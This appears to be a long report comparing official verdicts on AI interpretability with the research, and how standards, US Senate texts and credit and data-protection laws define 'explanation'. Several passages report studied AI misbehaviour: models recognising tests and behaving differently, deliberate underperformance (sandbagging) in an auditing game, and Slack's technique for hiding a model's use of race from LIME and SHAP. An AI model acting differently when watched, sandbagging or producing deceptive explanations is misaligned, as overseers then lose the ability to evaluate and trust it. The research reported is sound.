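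Anthropic researchers reported more encouraging results that month, after tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas led to the answer, Austin, and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because they changed the mechanism and correctly predicted the result. But they estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

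Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) called interpretability a "key enabler" of other safety methods. It also acknowledged that analysis of individual weights, which can give the most confidence, had not yet been done on language models larger than toy models. The British officials had also used the word "toy" a year and a half earlier.

Also in April, Singapore's government brought scientists, companies and officials together to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws on their discussions and on published work. The participants thought mechanistic interpretability was the only way to assess what happens inside a model. They set a goal of developing methods that scale to large models and beat "black-box baselines", simpler methods that use only inputs and outputs. They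 also warned that current explanation tools were often unreliable.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team set out what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. It would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on them, and use the simplest method that worked. The older, more ambitious goal was to explain a network completely. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six research orientations, each with its own drawbacks. A pragmatic researcher may find a monitor without knowing why it works, and the monitor could then fail when conditions change, while an ambitious researcher may spend years on an explanation that nobody can use.

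### Internal analysis before release

Some developers began using interpretability on models before releasing them. In September 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched could pass every behavioural test. Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests and reran some of the tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases.

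This is probably the best argument for looking inside models, because behavioural tests alone could not have given the same information. It is limited, though, since the researchers could not be sure they had suppressed only the awareness of being tested, and the change might have affected behaviour in other ways. Anthropic used the result alongside ordinary tests and did not treat it as proof that the model was safe.

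Developers have also used internal signals to monitor deployed models. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that check Gemini's activations for signs of misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes built on the simple linear probe that had done so well in 2025. They may count as a success for interpretability, depending on the definition, because they use a model's internals and help to control it but do not explain how it works.

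### The official verdicts of 2026

Bengio's group published two short updates between its full reports. In October, the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on capabilities, reported that some AI systems had behaved strategically during evaluations, which could make them harder to oversee. The Second Key Update, on safeguards, followed in November. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that developers could monitor a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs, but that this monitoring had "substantial limitations". Developers could also try to remove a concept such as violence from a model's internal representations, though a skilled person could often undo this by training the model further.

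The second full report, again a synthesis of existing research, followed on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that interpretability techniques remained unreliable, depended on major simplifying assumptions, could mislead people and could not provide quantifiable assurances.

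That July, a second Singapore document examined more closely how companies were using the methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on a conference in May and on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several Chinese companies and government institutes.

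They reported that some developers used interpretability to supplement evaluations of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) and to monitor models in use. But they found it unclear how much "unique, practical value" mechanistic interpretability offered, if any. In the same passage, they listed unique ways to identify deception and other harmful behaviour among its advantages. The two statements are consistent if the first is about current performance and the second is about what the methods might eventually do.

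The 2026 document changed the goal slightly, making it more sceptical. A year earlier, the participants had asked researchers to develop methods that beat simpler ones. Now the main goal was to find out whether and how new methods could do so. Simple probes had often done well in the intervening year.

### The government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, mostly publish tests of particular models. The British institute also provided part of the secretariat for the international reports, so it contributed to their assessments.

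Its own research includes *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether interpretability and other methods can detect models that deliberately do badly on a test to hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models using behaviour, internals or additional training, but could not reliably tell them from the honest ones.

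Additional training was the most useful approach. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to bring out a deceptive model's full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it did not reliably identify the deceptive ones. Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers use this kind of training for now and keep researching other methods. The institute has a team dedicated to this problem and so had good reason to want internal analysis to work, which makes the poor result more believable.

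The need for such methods has since grown. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If models nearly always suspect a test, evaluators can learn less from their good behaviour in tests, and evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable, though not more reliable.

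American officials have published less on this question. In late 2024 the US institute and its British partner tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release, and in 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tests of capabilities and safeguards show that in practice the US government judged models largely by their behaviour, but they did not assess interpretability research.

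### Readable neurons

In late 2026 two groups questioned the usual view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For example, a neuron might be strongly positive for text about cooking and strongly negative for text about law. Looking only at the size of its activations would show a confusing mixture of recipes and contracts, but separating them by sign would show two clear functions. Counting this way, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function.

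Anthropic researchers reached a related conclusion a month later in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron rarely contributes to two unrelated concepts at once. It may contribute to several concepts on different occasions, but the context would usually make clear which one is involved.

If these results hold for other models, researchers could study neurons directly, which would lose less information than using sparse autoencoders. Superposition would also seem less of an obstacle. However, both results are recent, and a list of what each neuron does does not explain how millions of them produce an answer. Neither group has shown that readable neurons make it easier to detect a deceptive model.

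All the international assessments came out before this work. It may make the next one more optimistic about finding the parts of a network, but a more optimistic judgement about safety would need different evidence, such as a repeat of the sandbagging experiment in which the second team succeeds. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found it unclear whether current mechanistic methods were suitable for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also warned that partial or incorrect explanations could create false confidence, and that putting too much into interpretability could lead people to neglect other research.

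### How well the reviewers kept up

| Assessment | Verdict on interpretability | Compared with research at the time |
|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Explains little, and only in toy models | Matched it, though slightly harsh |
| Interim report, May 2024 | Nascent; practical value debated | Matched it on usefulness; overtaken on scale within days |
| First full report, January 2025 | Severely limited, with some progress | Matched it |
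| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Promising, but must beat simpler methods | Matched it |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Unreliable; no quantifiable assurances | Matched it |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | In use at some companies; unique value unclear | Matched it; too early for the work on neurons |

The official reviewers lagged only by the few months it takes to write and check a long report. They came closest to leading in May 2024, when they insisted on comparisons with simpler techniques, ten months before Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities because of such a comparison. But Stephen Casper, a member of the interim report's writing group, had already been arguing for such practical tests in his own research since at least 2023.

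The six similar assessments are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the same people contributed to several of them, and any blind spot those people had could appear in every one. Bengio commented on the British paper, chaired the international reports, sat on Singapore's steering committee and was a senior adviser to Barez and colleagues. Casper worked on the interim report, the second full report and the 2026 Singapore document, and co-wrote the paper with Sharkey.

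The best reason to trust this conclusion is that people outside this group, or with an interest in a more favorable answer, also reached it. Google DeepMind's team published results that counted against its own earlier work. Anthropic's researchers reported how often their tracing method failed.

### Whether governments acted on the verdict

The closest match in a policy text is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed on 1 November 2023, days after the British paper came out. It attributes some of the risks of frontier AI partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. The signatories gave this opacity claim as a reason for concern, but they were writing about what models can do, not how they work inside, and did not cite the paper. The declaration led mainly to more research and meetings, including the international report.

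The British government had announced the initial funding for what became the AI Security Institute that April, six months before the paper, so the paper cannot have prompted the decision. But officials may already have heard the same points from the experts they were consulting.

It is harder to tell whether America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 drew on the international experts' first full report. The plan's passage on interpretability resembles the experts' conclusion, six months earlier, that models' inner workings were "largely inscrutable". But the passage does not cite them, and it makes an argument about defence that they did not make. Dean Ball could easily have read the report, but he had wanted interpretability research before the report existed.

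The reviewers' verdict is also difficult to use as a reason for a particular policy, because they avoided policy advice and left ministers to decide what policy should follow. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the 2026 report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the organisers of the Singapore Consensus say that theirs is not a policy document.

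An official could quote the same page of the January 2025 report to support restricting models until somebody understands them or, as Amodei prefers, leaving interpretability out of the law for now.

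## Standards and official principles: how two meanings of explanation are mixed

Bengio's reviewers judged research into what happens inside a model. Officials who write principles and standards more often use the word "explainability", by which they mean reasons given to users, knowledge of a model's internals and sometimes simple disclosure.

For some models, the reasons for a decision and the mechanism that produced it are the same, so "explanation" can refer to either. If a bank decides on loans with a short decision tree, it can show a rejected applicant the branch that led to the refusal, and an auditor can read the whole tree. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call such models self-interpretable and write that "the model itself is the explanation". For a neural network, giving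 the reasons for a decision and describing the mechanism are different tasks, so the word "explanation" becomes ambiguous.

### Four official definitions

The word "explainability" appears in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) only in the heading of the principle on transparency and explainability, and it is not among the defined terms. The principle, which the OECD revised in 2024, calls for "meaningful information" of four kinds. People should get a general understanding of AI systems, know when they are dealing with one, and have the information they need to challenge an output that harms them. Where "feasible and useful", they should also get plain information on the data, factors, "processes and/or logic" behind an output.

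"Processes" could include the computation inside a network. But because of the "and/or", a bank that listed only the main factors in a refusal would still satisfy the wording.

NIST's Phillips and colleagues were much more careful. They split the subject into four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs "and/or processes".
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
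- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that an explanation can satisfy the first principle without being correct, informative or intelligible. Even together with the second, that principle does not require the explanation to be true, which only the third does. Of the texts compared here, this one most clearly distinguishes a convincing explanation from a true one.

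The NIST principles are less clear about what happens inside a system. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) reports that the 2020 draft asked for reasons for all outputs. The final version added processes, which Phillips and colleagues define as the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, including its documentation and information about its data. A bank could describe all of these accurately without knowing what its neural network had learned.

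In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which covers how the system reached a decision. It defines interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in light of the system's purpose, which covers why the system reached the decision and what the decision means to the user.

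AI researchers use these terms in nearly the opposite way. People at Anthropic or Goodfire who study a network's mechanisms call their work interpretability, but in NIST's terms it would be explainability. The reversal probably comes from psychology. In another NIST report of 2021, David Broniatowski argued that interpretations are useful to policymakers and ordinary users, while explanations help developers debug a system.

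A joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC writes AI standards. Its 2022 vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A definition reproduced in the risk catalogue PromptRiskDB uses almost the same words and treats transparency separately, as the degree to which the right people get suitable information about the system. SHAP scores fit the ISO/IEC definition very well, which doesn't require knowledge of the system's mechanism.

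| Text | Meaning of "explainability" | Would SHAP scores do for the refused loan? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Undefined; information on factors, processes "and/or logic" | Yes |
| NIST, Four Principles, 2021 | Evidence or reasons for outputs "and/or processes" | Yes, but the accuracy principle also requires them to be correct |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Expressing the important factors behind a result | Yes |
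| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | A representation of the system's mechanisms | Doubtful; they fit NIST's "interpretability" better |

The standards writers knew they had not settled what explainability, interpretability and transparency mean. In January 2023 Britain's AI Standards Hub brought 20 experts together for a day to discuss the terms, and planned to send the results to the ISO/IEC committee. The committee was then working on one document about methods of explanation for different audiences and another about transparency. The document on explanation came out in 2025 as ISO/IEC TS 6254, with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title.

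### What reviews of policy texts found

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed strategies, reports, laws and standards on the subject that the EU, the US and the UK had published since 2018, collected from official websites. It lists 32 policy documents and 16 entries for standards. Three NIST publications are on both lists, so there are 45 separate items. Some of these were drafts, and some standards had only been announced.

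They first read the documents for common themes, including related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness. Then they compared these themes with research on explanation from computer science, ethics and human-computer interaction, and looked for gaps.

Nannini and colleagues concluded that policies often rest on "coarse notions" of what an explanation is. Most documents did not clearly define explainability or say whom it was for. Many referred to "end-users", which in the refused loan example could mean the loan officer who operates the system or the applicant who receives the decision. The EU's expert group on AI had used another word, "explicability", in 2019. It covered a system's capabilities and purpose as well as its decisions, so it would have included a statement of why the bank uses AI.

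The review also found that later documents did not always adopt good definitions. NIST's two 2021 reports examined explanation in depth, but the review found little of this in NIST's own framework two years later or in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The review is good evidence that official texts are ambiguous, since anyone can check its examples. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because Nannini and colleagues did not count the documents that defined the term or mixed its meanings. Their definitions also differ from NIST's. They define explainability as the ability to communicate insight into a system's inner functioning, and interpretability as a person's ability to understand the system directly.

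*AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) compares AI rules around the world with the OECD principle. It finds that governments share two main worries, that AI systems increasingly pass for people and that the systems are opaque, but respond with different requirements. A rule that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot therefore comes under "transparency and explainability", even though the disclosure doesn't explain how the chatbot works.

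The largest recent analysis has the same difficulty. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the Georgetown University research centre and researchers at MIT used a language model to rate how well more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive covered each type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that "Lack of Transparency" was among the five risks covered by the most documents. The category's full name is "Lack of transparency or interpretability", so a law on labelling AI products and a law on inspecting activations could both count towards it.

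The MIT researchers warn that most of the documents are American, many of them federal proposals that never became law. They also found that the language model tended to count a document as covering a risk when the document only used governance language. The result shows that transparency, in some sense, is a popular subject, but it can't show how many governments want anyone to study a model's internals.

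AGORA's own labels are better in that human annotators assign them based only on operative text, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. A document would not get a label just because its preamble mentions black boxes. But AGORA adapted its risk labels from NIST's framework, which lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI. A search by label would therefore probably return both kinds of document together.

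Annotators also sometimes disagree about which labels apply. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues report in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that two separate pairs of annotators labeled the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the least consistent of the 77 labels. Some records have no labels yet. AGORA's entry for the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still lists its labels as "in progress", so a search by label would miss the plan, which calls for research on explaining and interpreting model outputs.

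### The Senate's forum and roadmap

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private forums on AI. Schumer had originally announced one on "Transparency, explainability, and alignment", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. By the time the seventh forum met on November 29, the title had changed to "Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright", with no mention of alignment. The senators set aside three hours for it and expected to spend about half of that time on copyright and intellectual property.

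Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, "At its core, explainability is about transparency." He added that people who ask an AI system a question should be able to know where the answer came from. For a chatbot, this could mean a link to a web page, a list of the training documents that most influenced the answer, or an account of the computation. These are three different technical problems, and companies had already made a good start on providing links.

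By the end of the afternoon, Schumer was using the words differently. His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) put transparency and explainability under separate headings, using transparency to mean disclosure requirements and explainability to mean understanding why AI systems give the answers they do, especially in finance, health care and criminal justice. This is a clear improvement. The participants may deserve credit for it, but the discussion was private.

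The participants also differed in what they meant by explanation. WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) reports that Cynthia Rudin, who directs Duke University's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab, and Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, both warned the senators about black-box AI. Capps argued for alternatives to neural networks. Rudin has long held that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless it is impossible to build an equally accurate model that people can read. If she is right, banks should mostly stop using models whose decisions need a separate explanation.

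In its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, treated "transparency and explainability" as a matter of access for outside researchers. Its main example was a study of whether an AI system is associated with mental health problems among its users. A researcher would submit a calculation combining a company's data with health records and get back only the result. OpenMined presented it as an advantage that the researcher would never have to see the AI system.

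In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions as a roadmap for Senate committees. One section has the same title as the forum, but none of the section's nine recommendations is about explainability. They cover matters such as telling people when a product uses AI, the data that companies train on, and proof of where digital content came from.

The senators mentioned explainability in two other places. In the section on funding, they endorsed a target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI and listed "transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability, and security" as research topics. In the section on high-impact uses, they wrote that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a "clear understanding of how an automated system operates", and asked committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

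| Statement | Source | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Users should know where an answer came from | Schumer, opening | Disclosure of sources, or reasons |
| Congress should strengthen disclosure requirements | Schumer, closing | Disclosure |
| People must understand why systems give their answers | Schumer, closing | Reasons, or internal mechanism |
| Outsiders should be able to study a system without seeing it | OpenMined | Disclosure, through controlled access |
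| Companies should say when their products use AI | Working group | Disclosure |
| The law sometimes requires an understanding of how a system operates | Working group | Internal mechanism, or documentation |
| Committees should explore an explainability requirement | Working group | Not specified |
| Congress should fund research on explainability | Working group | Not specified |

None of these statements mentions post hoc explanation, although it would be the easiest way to satisfy several of them. A committee that took up the roadmap would have had to decide whether SHAP scores were enough. The senators could leave this open because the roadmap was not binding, but a bill that left it open would hand the decision to companies or courts.

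### What the confusion can cost

The most direct danger is that a company could meet a duty to explain with a plausible but false explanation. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to do this on purpose. They built a model that used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and designed it so that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP did not reveal this.

Both methods rely on altered copies that often don't resemble any real person, and Slack's team trained a detector to recognise them. The model used race to make decisions about real defendants but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector identified a copy. As a result, the explanations usually cited a feature that had nothing to do with the real decisions. A bank could do the same with loan applications, and its explanations would meet NIST's first two principles but fail the third.

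An auditor could catch this bank by comparing its decisions on real applications, without looking inside the model. The applicant cannot make that comparison because she sees only her own refusal and the reasons that came with it.

Most companies would not go to such trouble, and they may not need to, because attribution methods often disagree and a company can pick the one whose results look best. Nannini and colleagues worry that when providers have this much discretion, those with little interest in explanation will choose the easiest method. They also warn that an explanation can draw attention to the parts of a system that look compliant and leave out what the applicant could do to change the outcome. Phillips and colleagues point to the courts, where an inaccurate account of how an algorithm predicted rearrest could contribute to a miscarriage of justice.

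Money can also go to the wrong problem. If Congress had funded "explainability" as the roadmap proposed, because senators were worried about black boxes, an agency could legitimately have spent the whole sum on clearer screens for loan officers. DARPA spent part of its own programme on the psychology of explanation. Conversely, money meant to help rejected applicants could go to research on sparse autoencoders, which would not help them for years, if ever.

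Proven cases of this are hard to find because few governments say precisely enough what they want. Nannini and colleagues do describe a mismatch, though. Policymakers ask for several kinds of explanation, while most researchers have worked on the technical kind. That research mainly covers deep learning, although many organisations still rely on older, simpler models.

The third danger is that people cite progress on one meaning as progress on the other. Andreessen Horowitz's statements to lawmakers, which a later section covers, may be the best-known case. Less obviously, a company that follows NIST's framework could truthfully report that its model is interpretable because users understand what the outputs mean. An AI researcher would read the same sentence as a far stronger claim about the network's mechanisms. Someone could also quote the MIT ranking as proof that governments are already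 dealing with interpretability, when many of the documents may require only a label.

### The case for a broad word

Many people who write principles have good reasons to use broad words deliberately. Phillips and colleagues adopted a "deliberately broad definition" because people need different things from an explanation. A developer debugging a system may want a long technical report. A family in the path of a tornado needs a warning of a few words, since explaining the meteorology would only slow them down. A law that required a full account of the mechanism every time would often produce explanations nobody could use.

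Broad wording also helps a text last. The OECD wanted its recommendation to be flexible enough for a fast-moving field. When governments adopted the recommendation in 2019, few had heard of mechanistic interpretability, and a narrow definition from that year would probably have excluded it. Dozens of countries may also need some vagueness to reach an agreement. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) criticizes "transparency" for having too many meanings but accepts that a broad term can unite researchers from different fields behind a common goal.

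These arguments are strong for using a broad word in a statement of principles, but much weaker for using one in an operative clause, where somebody has to decide whether a company has complied. A regulator can adapt a requirement to its context and still define it. It could require a short list of reasons for the applicant and evidence about the model's internals for the auditor, and call both explanations. Phillips and colleagues show that this is possible by keeping a broad definition but treating clarity and accuracy as separate tests.

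A committee drafting the law on credit models could use the third principle from Phillips and colleagues and require reasons that correctly reflect how the model reached its decision. In theory, that would rule out Slack's trick. But Phillips and colleagues also write that researchers are still developing ways to measure whether an explanation is accurate. If the bank used a large neural network, a regulator might be unable to tell whether it had complied. Better measurement would depend partly on research into model internals, which is often overlooked when people use the word "explainability".

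## Laws and court rulings that require explanations

In many countries, a bank that rejects a loan application has to give the applicant reasons. The main laws on this do not require the bank to study its model's weights or activations. Their drafters assumed that a decision has reasons somebody can write down, and seldom asked whether that is true of a neural network.

### US credit law and the points system

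In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In a report that year, senators called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. They also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct a lender's mistakes.

Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. A lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it could give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant doesn't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

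The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to pick the reasons, which shows that its drafters had in mind the points systems lenders used. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income where the average applicant gets 35, 10 for her account balance where the average is 18, and 12 for time in her job where the average is 10. She is 15 points below average on income and 8 below on her balance, so the lender gives those two reasons. They accurately describe how the model produced her score, because the model only adds up points.

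A neural network does not assign separate points for income. SHAP can produce numbers that look much like such points, which is probably a large part of its appeal to lenders. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the points method, but a neural network has no points to compare a method's results with.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It said that not understanding their own methods was no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models."

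This is an opacity claim, but the bureau cited no research to support it. Its endnotes refer to the act, the regulation, two court cases and the Senate report. The bureau's argument did not depend on whether anyone could explain a neural network, because a lender that could not explain one had to use something else.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that no one should rely on unlawful guidance, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens. This reasoning did not concern black-box models. The withdrawal removed only the bureau's explicit warning about post hoc methods. The act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons.

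### The European dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22). There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. A company that makes such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains someone's data (Articles 13 and 14) and when the person asks for it (Article 15).

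The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered statements at the front of an EU law that give its purpose, and they are not binding on their own.

Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding text but the negotiators had left it out. They also argued that a company has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any decision, so the information can only describe how the system works in general. They read Article 15 the same way because it has the same wording.

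Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her rights, and that someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why she was refused. They also noted that a person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision.

Selbst and Powles had the better argument about the law's purpose, although the drafting history counted against them. Both sides were arguing mostly about the law's text. Whether anyone could explain a complex model was a side issue, because the answer would not have settled what the negotiators had agreed to.

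### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, whom the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated a poor risk.

The credit agency had to explain the score even though it was the phone company that had turned her down. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court had held in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

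CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached her credit score. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but withheld further details, citing trade secrecy. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough.

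A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

The EU judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain briefly and clearly the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

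That is very close to the counterfactual explanation proposed by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Two of the three had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway. A company can produce a counterfactual without understanding its model's internals, and it is easier to check than a LIME score. If the agency tells CK that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract, anyone with access to the model can enter the two extra years and see whether the result changes.

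The judges neither had nor needed technical evidence about neural networks. The expert's request for a formula and for ranges suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used something like the American points systems. The judges added that the complexity of an operation does not release a company from its duty to explain. They based this on the regulation's purpose of letting people contest decisions, and did not consider what a company should do if it has no accurate explanation to give.

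The judges ruled out the Austrian law that generally let companies refuse access to protect trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information from the applicant has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The authority could therefore receive all of a neural network's weights. Interpretability research would help the authority, because without it the authority could do little with the weights except run the model.

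### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A later section covers the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

Article 13 requires a developer to make its system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that, where applicable, cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" leaves a developer some room to argue that its system has no such ability.

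Under Article 86, the bank must give the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A bank could probably comply by describing the procedure and listing the factors that counted most. It could use SHAP to produce the list.

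The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained a version of Article 13 but no right to an explanation, which Parliament added in 2023. In a recital, the lawmakers cited concerns about the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems as a reason for the duties on developers. They seem to have assumed that this opacity could be remedied. Article 14, on human oversight, calls for the people in charge of a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available, but it sets no standard for how good those tools must be.

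None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but the EU institutions agreed in May to delay them. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in another chapter of the act, but it is probably delayed too, because the EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

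The Commission had asked for the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the delay to wider worries about overregulating AI. Neither reason concerns how well anyone can explain a model.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for loan screening, must tell users in advance that a service relies on it. They must also draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them, and the data used to develop the system.

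They have to do this only as far as is technically possible. No other law discussed here so openly limits its requirement to what current science allows. A company could argue that SHAP scores are the best available explanation of its neural network, and it would probably be right for now.

The act may also fail to protect the refused applicant. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it defines users as those who receive AI products or services and places no duties on them. A bank that buys a screening tool might count as a user, and then the duty to explain would fall on a vendor that never deals with the applicant. The applicant would still have some protection, because South Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions since 2024.

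Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation from a company whose automated decision significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law does not define "explanation", so a post hoc one would probably satisfy it.

The other rule, which took effect in March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend or rank content, set prices or dispatch workers. Companies must publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms, and must explain any use of an algorithm that significantly affects a user's interests. Companies with influence over public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The clause that mentions explainability concerns how services select and rank content, and it only encourages companies to make this more explainable.

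China's data protection law and recommendation rule both came out more than two years before TC260, the Chinese standards committee, listed poor explainability as a safety risk. The law gives people rights against companies, much as the GDPR does, and the rule was also meant to control what people see online. Neither goal depends on a view about whether researchers can understand a neural network.

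### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but it replaced the law before it took effect. The original act would have required a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to explain how, and how much, the AI system had contributed. Companies complained about the burden, and Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts.

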